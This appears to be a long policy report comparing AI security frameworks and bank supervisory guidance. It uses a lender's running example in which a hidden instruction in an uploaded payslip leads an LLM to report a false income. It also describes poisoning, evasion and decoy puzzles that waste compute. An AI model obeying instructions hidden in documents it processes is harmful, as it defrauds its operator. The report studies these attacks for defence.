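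The draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" for outcomes where no AI-specific considerations were found. This is clearly right for some outcomes. NIST gives the example of encryption, which works the same way on stored model weights as on any other stored data. Some commenters objected that the phrase can hide differences, because LLMs have risks that go beyond standard controls, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights.

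Other commenters wanted the definition to remind organisations to protect AI components, their integrations and their outputs, so that results stay verifiable. NIST included this reminder in one of its proposed definitions but preferred a shorter one without it. The omitted wording fits the lender's problem almost exactly, because its extraction model is integrated with its scoring model and nobody verifies the result that passes between them. An organisation could do this work without a reminder, but the reminder would have applied even to outcomes where NIST had found nothing specific to AI.

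NIST counted more than 1,400 comments from the workshop and the consultation, which closed on 30 January 2026. Participants asked for more examples, especially of agents, but warned against guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them useless. In August, NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) to inform the next draft. In mid-November, the status on NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be the initial public draft, so the profile is at least two steps from being final.

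The draft could matter before then. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's analysis, describes it as non-binding but suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. That seems likelier for a final version than for a draft whose ratings NIST may remove. An auditor also couldn't strictly certify a lender against the profile, because the lender would choose its own target outcomes, compare them with its current practices and keep evidence of the difference.

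### Duties by life-cycle stage in the UK code

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles, each with numbered provisions, arranged in five stages from design to the end of a system's life. In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement for complying with the code, and "should" marks a recommendation.

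Most provisions begin with the role responsible for carrying them out. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator embeds or deploys a model or system in its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls permission to use the data and maintains its integrity. One organisation can have several of these roles.

| Stage | Example of a provision | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
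| Design | Analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning and membership inference | Developers and system operators |
| Development | Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings (a "should") | Developers |
| Deployment | Tell end-users how the system will use and store their data | System operators |
| Maintenance | Log system and user actions to support investigations | System operators |
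| End of life | Involve data custodians and delete data securely when retiring a model | Developers and system operators |

For the scoring model, the lender has all three roles. For the extraction model, the supplier is the developer and the lender is the system operator, although the lender might also become a developer if it fine-tuned the model. This division is the code's main advantage over a list of controls, because it shows a lender what it can reasonably expect from its supplier.

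Under the code, developers have to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help system operators evaluate changes, for instance by giving them a preview or letting them stay on a numbered version. This would ease the problem of vendor updates at short notice. But the code is voluntary and a supplier can ignore it, so a lender that wants these things should put them in the contract.

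The code is less helpful about the payslip. It requires developers, system operators and data custodians to apply appropriate checks and sanitisation to data and inputs. The lender has that duty on nearly every reading, because it operates both models. But the code divides duties between organisations, and the lender needs to divide this one between two of its own teams. It could establish that "the system operator" is responsible for the income figure and still have neither team checking it.

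The code applies one set of principles to all AI systems, including those with deep neural networks, such as generative AI, and has no separate chapter for classical models. Some provisions matter more for one kind of model. For example, a gradient-boosted model has no system prompt to log. Limiting how often outsiders can query a model does more to protect a scoring model, which a fraud ring might want to copy, than it does to protect an LLM that anyone can rent.

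The government published an implementation guide with the code. The guide shows how the principles apply differently to a chatbot, a fraud detection system, an LLM provider and a smaller organisation using an open LLM. The lender would find both its kinds of model there, but in separate examples, so it would have to work out for itself what to do where the two interact.

### The ETSI standard

The British government intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard. It took the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and governments from around the world. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then developed the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026.

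EN 304 223 keeps the code's 13 principles, five stages and division of duties. It differs mainly in status. National standards bodies across Europe adopt European Standards, and a buyer can cite one in a contract more easily than another country's code of practice. Following the standard does not by itself show that a lender has met the EU AI Act.

ETSI described its 2025 specification as having 72 trackable principles beneath the 13 main ones. An assessor can ask for evidence on each provision at that level. Some are easy to check, such as whether a log of prompt changes exists. Others depend on words such as "appropriate", and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a filter for hidden text was an appropriate check on a payslip. Neither the code nor the standard sets a maximum attack success rate, so a weak defence and a strong one could both pass.

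### Joint guidance on data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers the data used to train and operate AI systems, through six life-cycle stages from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It addresses data owners and users more than model makers.

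The guidance focuses on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Drift is outside NIST's taxonomy, but including it makes sense in guidance for people who manage data, because the same monitoring might reveal both malicious and ordinary changes. For example, a sudden change in the scoring model's inputs could come from a dishonest broker or a recession.

The agencies recommend ten practices, mostly familiar from ordinary data security. They ask organisations to record where data came from, use cryptographic hashes to detect alterations, digitally sign trusted versions, encrypt stored data, restrict access and delete data securely. An auditor could check most of these by inspecting files and logs. The same practices apply to every kind of AI. The attacks the agencies describe are mainly forms of poisoning, including one in which attackers buy lapsed web domains.

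This guidance suits the lender's records of past loans well. If the lender reviews and signs each quarter's training data, any later change to a repayment record will invalidate the signature. The signature would not expose a fictitious loan that was already in the data when the lender signed it.

If payroll companies signed the payslips they issued, the lender could also detect a sentence that an applicant had added afterwards. A dishonest payroll company could still sign a payslip that already contained the instruction. Most payslips that applicants upload today presumably carry no signature, so the lender would need another check for those.

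### Germany and France treat the two types differently

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has separate documents for classical machine learning and large language models. Its AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), published in 2021, before ChatGPT, sets criteria for cloud services that use machine learning, including criteria for robustness against attacks. An independent auditor can assess a provider against them and issue a report. Of the documents discussed here, AIC4 offers the firmest way to check compliance, but it applies to cloud services, whereas the lender runs its own scoring model.

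The BSI's later publications on LLMs include one on generative AI models and one on countermeasures to evasion attacks on LLMs. Unlike NIST, the BSI counts prompt injections and jailbreaks as kinds of evasion, because the attacker changes an input to a finished model. A lender with offices in Germany and the United States could therefore find the same payslip attack called "evasion" in BSI guidance and "indirect prompt injection" in NIST guidance. One advantage of the BSI's wording for a mixed system is that both of the lender's teams would use the same word.

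France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published 35 security recommendations in April 2024 that cover only generative AI. It groups attacks into manipulation, infection and exfiltration, which correspond roughly to misleading inputs, poisoning and the theft of information. One recommendation is to forbid the automated use of AI for critical actions on an organisation's information systems. A lender that extended this caution from its information systems to its business decisions would require some check between an LLM's answer and a payment.

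The documents differ in how many sets of measures they have, how they deal with attacks and what an assessor could test:

| Guidance | Sets of measures | Are attacks named? | How someone could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | One for each type of AI | Yes, by NIST identifier | Assess each control, with its parameters filled in |
| Cyber AI Profile | One | Yes, under some outcomes | Compare present outcomes with the organisation's own targets |
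| UK code and EN 304 223 | One, with duties divided by role | A few, as examples | Ask for evidence on each "shall" |
| *AI Data Security* | One | Yes, mainly poisoning | Inspect hashes, signatures, access records and risk assessments |
| BSI | Separate documents | Yes | Independent audit under AIC4, for cloud services |
| ANSSI | Generative AI only | Yes, in three groups | Review against the 35 recommendations |

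### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers who treat the two attacks as the same problem will look for a complete fix that may never come.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. LLMs have no equivalent internal boundary. Developers can mark a document such as a payslip as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. The NCSC calls an LLM an inherently confusable deputy. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its legitimate powers.

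The NCSC recommends reducing both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. Ordinary software, not the LLM, should limit what the system can do. When a model reads material from an outsider, the system should restrict the model to that outsider's privileges. Organisations should also keep enough logs to notice failed attempts. If the remaining risk is too great, the NCSC advises that the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

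The BSI likewise offers a range of countermeasures without presenting any of them as complete, and NIST's taxonomy advises designers to assume that injection is possible. This guidance does not prove that a full solution is impossible, and the NCSC qualifies its own statement with "may". Models have become harder to attack, but a lender that did not limit the loss from each successful attack would still be relying on the model to resist them.

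Much of the advice on containment concerns agents, but the NCSC's point about privileges also applies to a lender whose extraction model has no tools. An applicant can claim an income but has no authority to confirm it, and a model that has processed only the applicant's own file should have no more authority than the applicant. The lender could record the extracted income as a claim and let the scoring model use it for an automatic approval only after the deposit check has confirmed it.

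## How attack taxonomies and government guidance differ, and what mappings between them miss

The lender's staff now have some documents that describe attacks and others that list protective steps. They will probably want a crosswalk, a table that maps the entries of one framework to those of another, so that someone who has written "indirect prompt injection" in a risk register can look up what to do about it. The table's usefulness depends on how comparable the two kinds of document are.

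### Lists of attacks and lists of duties

| | Attack documents (NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS) | Government guidance (NIST's overlays, the UK code) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An attack or technique | A control or duty, sometimes with a named role |
| Intended reader | People who design, test or defend AI systems | People who assign security work and have to prove its completion |
| Standard of evidence | Published research for NIST; at least a laboratory demonstration for ATLAS | Mostly expert judgement and public consultation |
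| Speed of revision | Monthly for ATLAS; almost 20 months from NIST's 2025 edition to its next draft | A year from the UK code to the European Standard; over a year from NIST's overlay proposal without a full draft |
| Test of completeness | Whether anyone can find an attack it omits | Whether the organisation has met every item that applies |
| Legal force | None | Mostly none, though US federal agencies must use NIST's general catalogue and customers can write guidance into contracts |

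Mappings between attack taxonomies and government guidance can hide differences in evidence. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and MITRE grades each ATLAS technique by how far anyone has developed or used it. The overlays and the UK code have no similar grades for controls. A crosswalk can therefore link an attack that criminals have used to a control that nobody has tested against it, and that row will look as well supported as any other.

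An organisation can also fulfil every duty on a list while new attacks continue to appear. If the lender meets every requirement of the UK code in March, and MITRE adds a technique that works against the extraction model in April, the lender still complies with the code but is exposed to the new attack. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes governance frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as valuable for setting expectations but "primarily normative", meaning that they set out what organisations ought to do. Someone else has to work out whether doing it would stop a given attack.

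The contrast between taxonomies and guidance has exceptions. NIST publishes both, and its draft overlays cite the taxonomy's attack identifiers. Vassilev and colleagues discuss mitigations beside each group of attacks and intend their terminology to inform later practice guides. ATLAS also lists mitigations but leaves readers to choose among them. The UK code, which is guidance, names a few attacks as examples.

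### A crosswalk for three attacks

The table below follows three attacks from NIST's taxonomy to the July 2026 data of MITRE ATLAS (2026), then to the nearest government controls.

| Attack | NIST identifier | ATLAS technique | Nearest government controls | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a classifier | .022, .025 | T0043, Craft Adversarial Data; T0015, Evade AI Model | SI-04(02), automatic monitoring; SI-10, input checks | Each control also serves against other attacks |
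| Poisoning of training data | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 | T0020, Training Data Poisoning | RA-05, scanning; AC-06, least privilege; signed datasets | One attack needs many controls |
| Indirect prompt injection | .015 | T0051.001, Indirect | SI-10, input checks; SI-15, output checks | No specific control from NIST yet |

A crosswalk generated by software from the misplaced identifiers in NIST's outline would be wrong for evasion. It would direct the scoring team to threat modelling and omit SI-04(02), the monitoring control that does mention evasion.

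Five NIST identifiers for poisoning map to one ATLAS technique, T0020, because MITRE's description of it includes targeted errors, general loss of performance and backdoors. That one technique requires several controls. To deal with the dishonest broker, the lender would need to restrict who can edit loan records, check that new loans are genuine, sign the dataset after that check and watch for sudden changes in the next model. If a crosswalk listed only "signed datasets" as the control for poisoning, the lender could mark it as dealt with after just one of these steps.

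A control that defends against several attacks creates a different problem, because each row of a mapping shows only part of what the control does. Input checking under SI-10 can catch an impossible instalment, a false income from a doctored payslip and a misreading of a smudged one. Someone reviewing only the evasion row might decide that the check costs too much for the fraud it prevents. Removing it would also remove a defence against injection and against misreadings of smudged payslips, which the mapping doesn't list because they involve no attacker.

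NIST's published overlay material has no control specifically for indirect prompt injection. SI-10 and SI-15 come from NIST's general control catalogue and don't mention language models. The UK code's duty to check inputs covers this attack but doesn't describe it. Germany's BSI presents its countermeasures only as options, so an auditor could not simply use them as a checklist.

An empty cell in a crosswalk may only mean that nobody has done the mapping. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue that links defences to attacks through "artifacts", such as the files or network traffic that an attack touches. D3FEND's page for the ATLAS technique *Infer Training Data Membership* lists no artifacts and includes a request for contributions, so it shows no related defences. Yet differential privacy limits membership inference, as NIST's taxonomy explains. A lender that relied on D3FEND alone could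 conclude that it had no defence.

### Why software cannot simply match the words

A better-developed crosswalk exists for conventional intrusions. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has manually mapped ATT&CK techniques to the controls in SP 800-53. *SMSI* (2026), a study of automated threat modelling, treats that mapping as correct when testing its own method. *SMSI* also describes an attempt by Sahu and Speretta to reduce the manual work by comparing the wording of an organisation's security documents with that of NIST's controls. Their method could suggest relevant families of controls, but a person still had to adapt them.

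In the payslip example, a program matching controls to "hidden instruction in an uploaded file" would probably rank SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands, near the top, although that control detects only system-level commands. The program could miss the deposit check, which shares few words with any description of prompt injection because it works without the lender finding the instruction.

### Five attacks reported missing from ATLAS

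In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues published tables that map their eleven types of attack to NIST's taxonomy and to ATLAS. They found two of their types, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, missing from NIST's taxonomy. They also named five attacks that ATLAS did not show. The July 2026 data contain related text for all five, although some of the matches are loose:

| Attack | Nearest text in ATLAS | How close it is |
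|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference: deducing an undisclosed detail about someone in the training data | Invert AI Model (T0024.001) mentions reconstructing sensitive features | Fairly close |
| Property inference: learning facts about the training data as a whole | Infer Training Data Membership (T0024.000) mentions global characteristics of the data | Close, under another attack's name |
| Prompt stealing: usually, working out a prompt from the outputs it produced | Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056) | Loose, because it describes getting the prompt by injection or from a configuration file |
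| Adversarial fine-tuning: retraining a model to remove its safeguards | Poison AI Model (T0018.000) and LLM Jailbreak (T0054) both mention fine-tuning | Close |
| Rowhammer: flipping bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells | Poison AI Model (T0018.000) includes direct changes to a model's weights | Loose, because the entry does not mention memory hardware |

MITRE has not clearly filled all five of these gaps, and at least one may never have existed. The entry on membership dates from 2021, and its wording about global characteristics may be older than the criticism. Kiribuchi and colleagues seem to have looked for a separate entry for each attack, while MITRE sometimes puts two attacks in one entry. The lender would have to look for property inference in ATLAS under a title about whether one person's record was in the data, which is a different question.

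Even a careful mapping goes out of date. Kiribuchi and colleagues link model poisoning to T0058, Publish Poisoned Models. By July 2026, ATLAS had removed that number from its list of techniques and referred instead to T0115.001, a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. They also link code injection to T0018.001, then called Inject Payload. That number now refers to Modify AI Model Architecture, while hiding malicious code in a model file comes under T0018.002, Embed Malware. A reused number is worse than a missing one because the reader finds an entry about a somewhat different attack, with no sign that the number's meaning has changed. The lender should therefore note the ATLAS release beside each number, just as it notes the edition of NIST's taxonomy.

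### Seven groups of frameworks rated against six goals

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, compared frameworks in a different way. They looked at LLMs that customers use as cloud services and defined six security goals:

- The model and the application's prompts stay confidential.
- Users' data and the training data stay confidential.
- The model follows its provider's policy and the proper order of instructions (behavioural integrity).
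- The customer gets the model it contracted for and a correct bill (service integrity).
- The service stays responsive and its cost stays bounded under attack.
- People can trace outputs and audit behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues rated how well each framework covers each goal. They counted a goal as covered if the framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, partly covered if the framework addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category, and not covered otherwise. They cite the clause behind most ratings, so readers can check those.

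The seven groups include threat lists from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. For three of the goals, the ratings of six groups are as follows:

| Framework group | Behavioural integrity | Service integrity | Availability and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Covered | Partly | Covered |
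| MITRE ATLAS | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| CSA threat taxonomy and red-teaming guide | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile | Covered | Partly | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | No clause cited |

The seventh group consists of Chinese rules for generative AI services. Zhou and colleagues cite clauses from it on content, personal information, labelling, training data and model security.

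A "partly" rating can mean that a framework imposes full duties on only some systems. The EU AI Act has this rating for behavioural integrity because its relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems and to the most powerful general-purpose models. A lender whose credit scorer counts as high-risk has a full legal duty for that system, while a firm with no systems or models in those categories has none. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same rating because its controls address the goal only at the level of the management system.

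No framework in the study fully covers service integrity from the customer's side. Zhou and colleagues define it with two conditions. For every input *x* in the customer's workload,

*D(S(x), M₀(x)) ≤ ε* and *c(x) = π(τ(x))*.

*S(x)* is the range of answers the service gives, with their probabilities, and *M₀(x)* is the same for the model in the contract. *D* measures the distance between them, and *ε* allows for harmless differences between computers. In the second condition, *c(x)* is the bill, *τ(x)* is the number of tokens actually used (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), and *π* is the published price. The frameworks deal with malicious components from a supplier, but none requires that the customer be able to check which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

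This affects the lender's extraction model, particularly if the lender buys access through a reseller. In a mid-2024 audit cited by Zhou and colleagues, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. If a provider made such a change, the lender's last test with doctored payslips would have been on a model it was no longer using. With a closed model, the lender has no published weights for comparison, but it can run the same payslips every week and look for changes in the answers, although it couldn't verify the bill that way.

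OWASP, MITRE and the CSA all list resource abuse as a risk, yet none of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues classified was designed against it. MITRE ATLAS calls the technique Cost Harvesting (T0034) and rates it "feasible", the lowest of its evidence levels. In one attack in the study, the attacker puts decoy puzzles in a document. A reasoning model works through them at the customer's expense, taking up to 46 times as long on one set of questions, and still gives the right answer. An applicant could put such puzzles in a payslip, and a check on the income would find nothing wrong.

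The absence of defences is less serious than it seems, because the 50 defences come from research papers on LLM services, and researchers have little reason to publish papers on spending limits. The lender can cap the length of the model's output, limit uploads per applicant and set an alert on the monthly bill. The study found little research on whether those limits would stop a determined attacker without blocking honest applicants.

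The payslip attack is a breach of behavioural integrity, which all six groups in the table cover at least in part. These ratings show that a framework mentions this kind of attack, not that it covers the lender's loss. That loss occurs a step later, when the false income enters the scoring model. Zhou and colleagues deliberately study only language models and the applications around them, so their scheme does not cover a credit scorer.

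### The case for a single framework

A single framework would spare the lender much duplication. Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that NIST repeats descriptions because it divides attacks by type of AI and attacker's goal. They point out that indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) describe identical attacks in terms of different goals. In their own classification, "evasion" means the same thing for a decision tree and an LLM.

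Classifying attacks by technique lets the lender record it as evasion when an applicant rewords a job description to sway an LLM classifier. NIST's generative index has no entry for this attack, and ATLAS tags Evade AI Model for predictive AI only.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes UGAF-ITS, which combines the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act into twelve controls for intelligent transport systems. In principle, a firm that has to satisfy all three could collect its evidence once.

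### The case for separate frameworks

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also explains how such a merger can go wrong. Most crosswalks match one control to another but leave out three differences that determine whether the match is sound: each document's legal status, what it governs, and the concept of risk behind it. As a result, a mapping can fail without anyone noticing.

All three differences could affect the lender. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, while the EU AI Act is law, so evidence that satisfies a certifier may not satisfy a regulator. The ISO standard governs an organisation's management system, whereas the Act's high-risk requirements apply to particular AI systems, so a company-wide certificate would not show that the lender's scoring model is robust. The lender's security team mainly wants to avoid paying out bad loans, but the law also covers harm to applicants whom a manipulated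 model wrongly refuses. Automatically refusing every doubtful payslip would reduce bad loans but harm applicants whose payslips are genuine.

If a single framework required the kind of proof that is possible for parts of the scoring model, the LLM would always fail, but if it required only testing, the lender would have no reason to obtain that proof. A single framework would also be difficult to update. MITRE can change its list every month because nobody has to comply with it, whereas an auditor needs text that stays the same for at least the length of the audit.

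### Both approaches tried on the payslip

If a unified framework required the lender to validate the inputs to every AI model, the LLM team would check the type and size of each file. The scoring team would check that the income was a positive number below some maximum. Both teams could report that they had met the control even if neither had caught a false income.

ATLAS is already a unified catalogue of attacks, and it describes the payslip attack in detail. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) includes malicious instructions hidden in invoices, and LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) mentions text in the same colour as its background. The injection is T0051.001, and the bad loan is Financial Harm (T0048.000). MITRE tags all four for generative and agentic AI, but only Financial Harm for predictive AI as well. If the scoring team filtered the matrix by "Predictive AI", it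 would see Financial Harm but not the three techniques that led to it.

Separate frameworks would give each team better instructions. The LLM team would strip hidden text and restrict the model's answer to a number, which would stop some attacks outright. The scoring team would monitor applications for unusual patterns and might notice if three hundred people suddenly reported the same income. But both teams could complete their lists without checking any reported income against bank deposits.

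On this test, keeping a record of the connections between the lender's models matters more than the number of frameworks. Separate control lists for each kind of model are probably the better choice, because each list can require the strongest evidence that kind allows. The lender also needs one short list, shared by both teams, of every place where one model's output becomes another's input, with an owner and a check for each. This lender has two such places, one where the income goes to the scoring model and one where the decision goes to the letter model.

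To make such a list, someone has to know that the connections exist, which is harder in a large bank than in this example. The literature is also little help in choosing the checks. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, only seven involved more than one layer of an LLM service, and none tested how defences in different layers work together.

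## How bank supervisors split or join classical and generative models

A bank's supervisor may ask how the bank controls its models, and the supervisor's guidance may depend on the kind of model. The US federal banking agencies' guidance for classical models, in place since April 2026, excludes generative AI and agents. In November, one of the agencies gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. The Bank of England applies one set of principles to both classical and generative models, and Singapore's regulator has proposed to do the same.

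If the lender is a US national bank with $5 billion in assets, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises it. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks at the federal level.

### What counts as a model in the April guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk management guidance that American banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it to national banks in its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

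The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex", and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes. A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models.

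This divides the lender's system in an awkward way:

| Part of the system | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Yes | It estimates a probability from data by statistical methods |
| Extraction model | No | It is generative, even though it returns a number |
| Letter model | No | It is generative |
| Rules that approve, refuse or refer | Probably not | They are fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them |
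| Check of income against bank deposits | Probably not | It is simple arithmetic |

The one check that would catch the false income is probably outside the guidance, along with the LLM that produced it. The agencies add that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The lender is therefore still expected to check its LLMs, but the footnote contains no principles for doing so.

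### What the agencies describe for the scoring model

The agencies base the level of oversight on a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that manage financial risk generally count as riskier. The lender's scoring model influences every personal loan, so it is material on both grounds. A model that predicts branch visits might only need to be listed and checked occasionally.

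The agencies describe keeping that list, called the model inventory, as common industry practice. They let each bank choose the fields, as long as the inventory contains enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together.

Banks usually validate a model before first using it. Validators examine its design, assumptions and data, then compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Monitoring continues this comparison as customers and markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

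Comparing predictions with outcomes may be a weak way to detect doctored payslips, even though borrowers with false incomes should default more often than the scoring model predicts. Suppose the model predicts that 400 of 10,000 loans (4%) will default. If 50 of the borrowers had doctored their payslips and 60% of those defaulted, the expected total would rise to 428. Chance alone moves the total by about 20 in either direction in a typical year, and a weaker economy could move it much more. The lender would probably not notice the extra 28 defaults, and it would have paid out the money long before they happened.

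The agencies apply the same principles to models from outside suppliers. If the lender bought a ready-made credit score, it would need to understand the score's design, development data and performance, even if the supplier kept the code secret. The lender also buys its LLMs, but the footnote excludes them from this advice.

The agencies also say banks should assess model risk in aggregate, including how models depend on one another and whether several rely on the same data. This is the closest they come to addressing the payslip problem. On a strict reading, however, the extraction model is not a "model", so the lender has only a scoring model and a data source. A good validator could still find the LLM by asking where the income field comes from, since the agencies list input quality among the factors in a model's inherent risk.

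### No mention of attackers

The guidance doesn't cover security or mention adversarial attacks. The agencies are concerned with models that go wrong because of poor assumptions, bad data, changed conditions or use for the wrong purpose. They call this last problem misuse, which has little to do with what NIST means by the word. In the agencies' sense, the lender would misuse its personal loan model by using it to score mortgages.

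A validator could test the scoring model against evasion as part of finding its limitations. But the lender could follow every principle in the guidance without running any attacks like those *FraudBench* ran on loan data. Banks' separate security obligations cover the computers that store the model and the loan records, but they don't necessarily lead anyone to check whether an applicant can gain approval by moving a date by three weeks.

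The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance has no section on credit scoring, so only its general principles now apply to the lender's most important model.

The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. A $5 billion bank that decides most of its loans by algorithm might well be such a bank.

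### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

On 4 November 2026, a second bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of super intelligence (SI), the government's new name for AI. The OCC prepared the framework using SI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

The OCC calls the framework "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems and refers examiners to the April principles for the rest. The boundary is not strict, because SI includes everything that federal agencies used to call AI, and the uses listed at the start include credit decisions and fraud detection. An examiner who uses the framework to review the extraction model would therefore have little reason to stop where that model's output feeds into the scoring model.

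The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner might ask the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | What may the extraction model read and return? |
| Risk | Risk classification | What happens if the income is wrong? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops a false income from reaching the scoring model? |
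| Oversight | Governance; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting | Who is responsible for the income figure? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the lender switch the LLM off and keep lending? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation; suppliers; internal audit | What evidence shows that the checks work? |

The questions are illustrations, but they address the lender's problem more directly than anything in the April guidance. The purpose pillar is especially useful. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank could describe a system's limits in testable terms and treat activity outside the approved purpose as a possible control failure, even if the result looks reasonable.

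The lender could define the extraction model's purpose as "return the gross monthly income printed on the page". The model would then have failed if it returned an income from a hidden sentence, even if the figure looked ordinary. A vaguer purpose, such as "help to process applications", would make it debatable whether the model had failed.

### Tiers based on consequences

The first step in the April guidance is to decide whether a system is a model. In the November framework, the OCC suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, how much a system may do by itself and the degree of human oversight. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. That principle could draw attention to this lender's approval rules, which are too simple to count as a model under the April guidance but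 may release the money.

After the components, the framework sets out four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) gives in full. In shortened form they are:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or money | Real-time credit decisions; autonomous payments; releasing a fraud hold |
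| 2, high | Acts directly under human monitoring, or carries great weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The extraction model could fit any of the top three tiers, depending on whether the lender judges it by its narrow task or by how its answer is used. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to any tier. Two competent examiners could therefore disagree about the same system.

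The choice of factors may encourage the narrower view. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for assigning tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, effect on customers or finances, autonomy, sensitivity of data, explainability and provenance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists two more under the general component on risk classification: the scope of a system's permissions and its interdependencies. Interdependency matters most in the payslip example, so a bank that used only the seven tiering factors could rate the extraction model as just a document reader.

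### Prompt injection, poisoning and human review

Unlike the April guidance, the framework deals directly with attackers. According to the National Law Review, the AI threats the framework identifies are prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leakage of sensitive information. The OCC treats an agent's broad permissions and access to tools as part of what an attacker can exploit. Suggested safeguards include limits on an agent's permissions and rate of actions, and a way to shut it down. The framework places adversarial and red-team testing under assurance.

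Poisoning and model extraction are at least as relevant to the lender's scoring model as to its LLMs, because the lender trained the scoring model on its own records and a fraud ring would want a copy. Yet these threats appear in the document aimed mainly at LLMs and agents. An examiner who followed the two documents closely might ask how the lender guards against poisoning in a model it rents, but not in the one it trained. Nothing prevents an examiner from asking about both, and it would be sensible to do so.

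The OCC gives considerable attention to whether human review is real. It distinguishes a person who approves each output before use (human-in-the-loop) from one who monitors a running system and can intervene (human-on-the-loop). Greenberg Traurig explains that in either case the person may need expertise, information, time and the authority to refuse.

A caseworker who approves 400 extracted incomes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the screen shows only the extracted figure, more time won't help, because a false income of $6,000 looks the same as a true one. If the screen also shows the payslip, the caseworker could spot the mismatch in a few seconds. For this attack, screen design may matter more than the number of reviewers.

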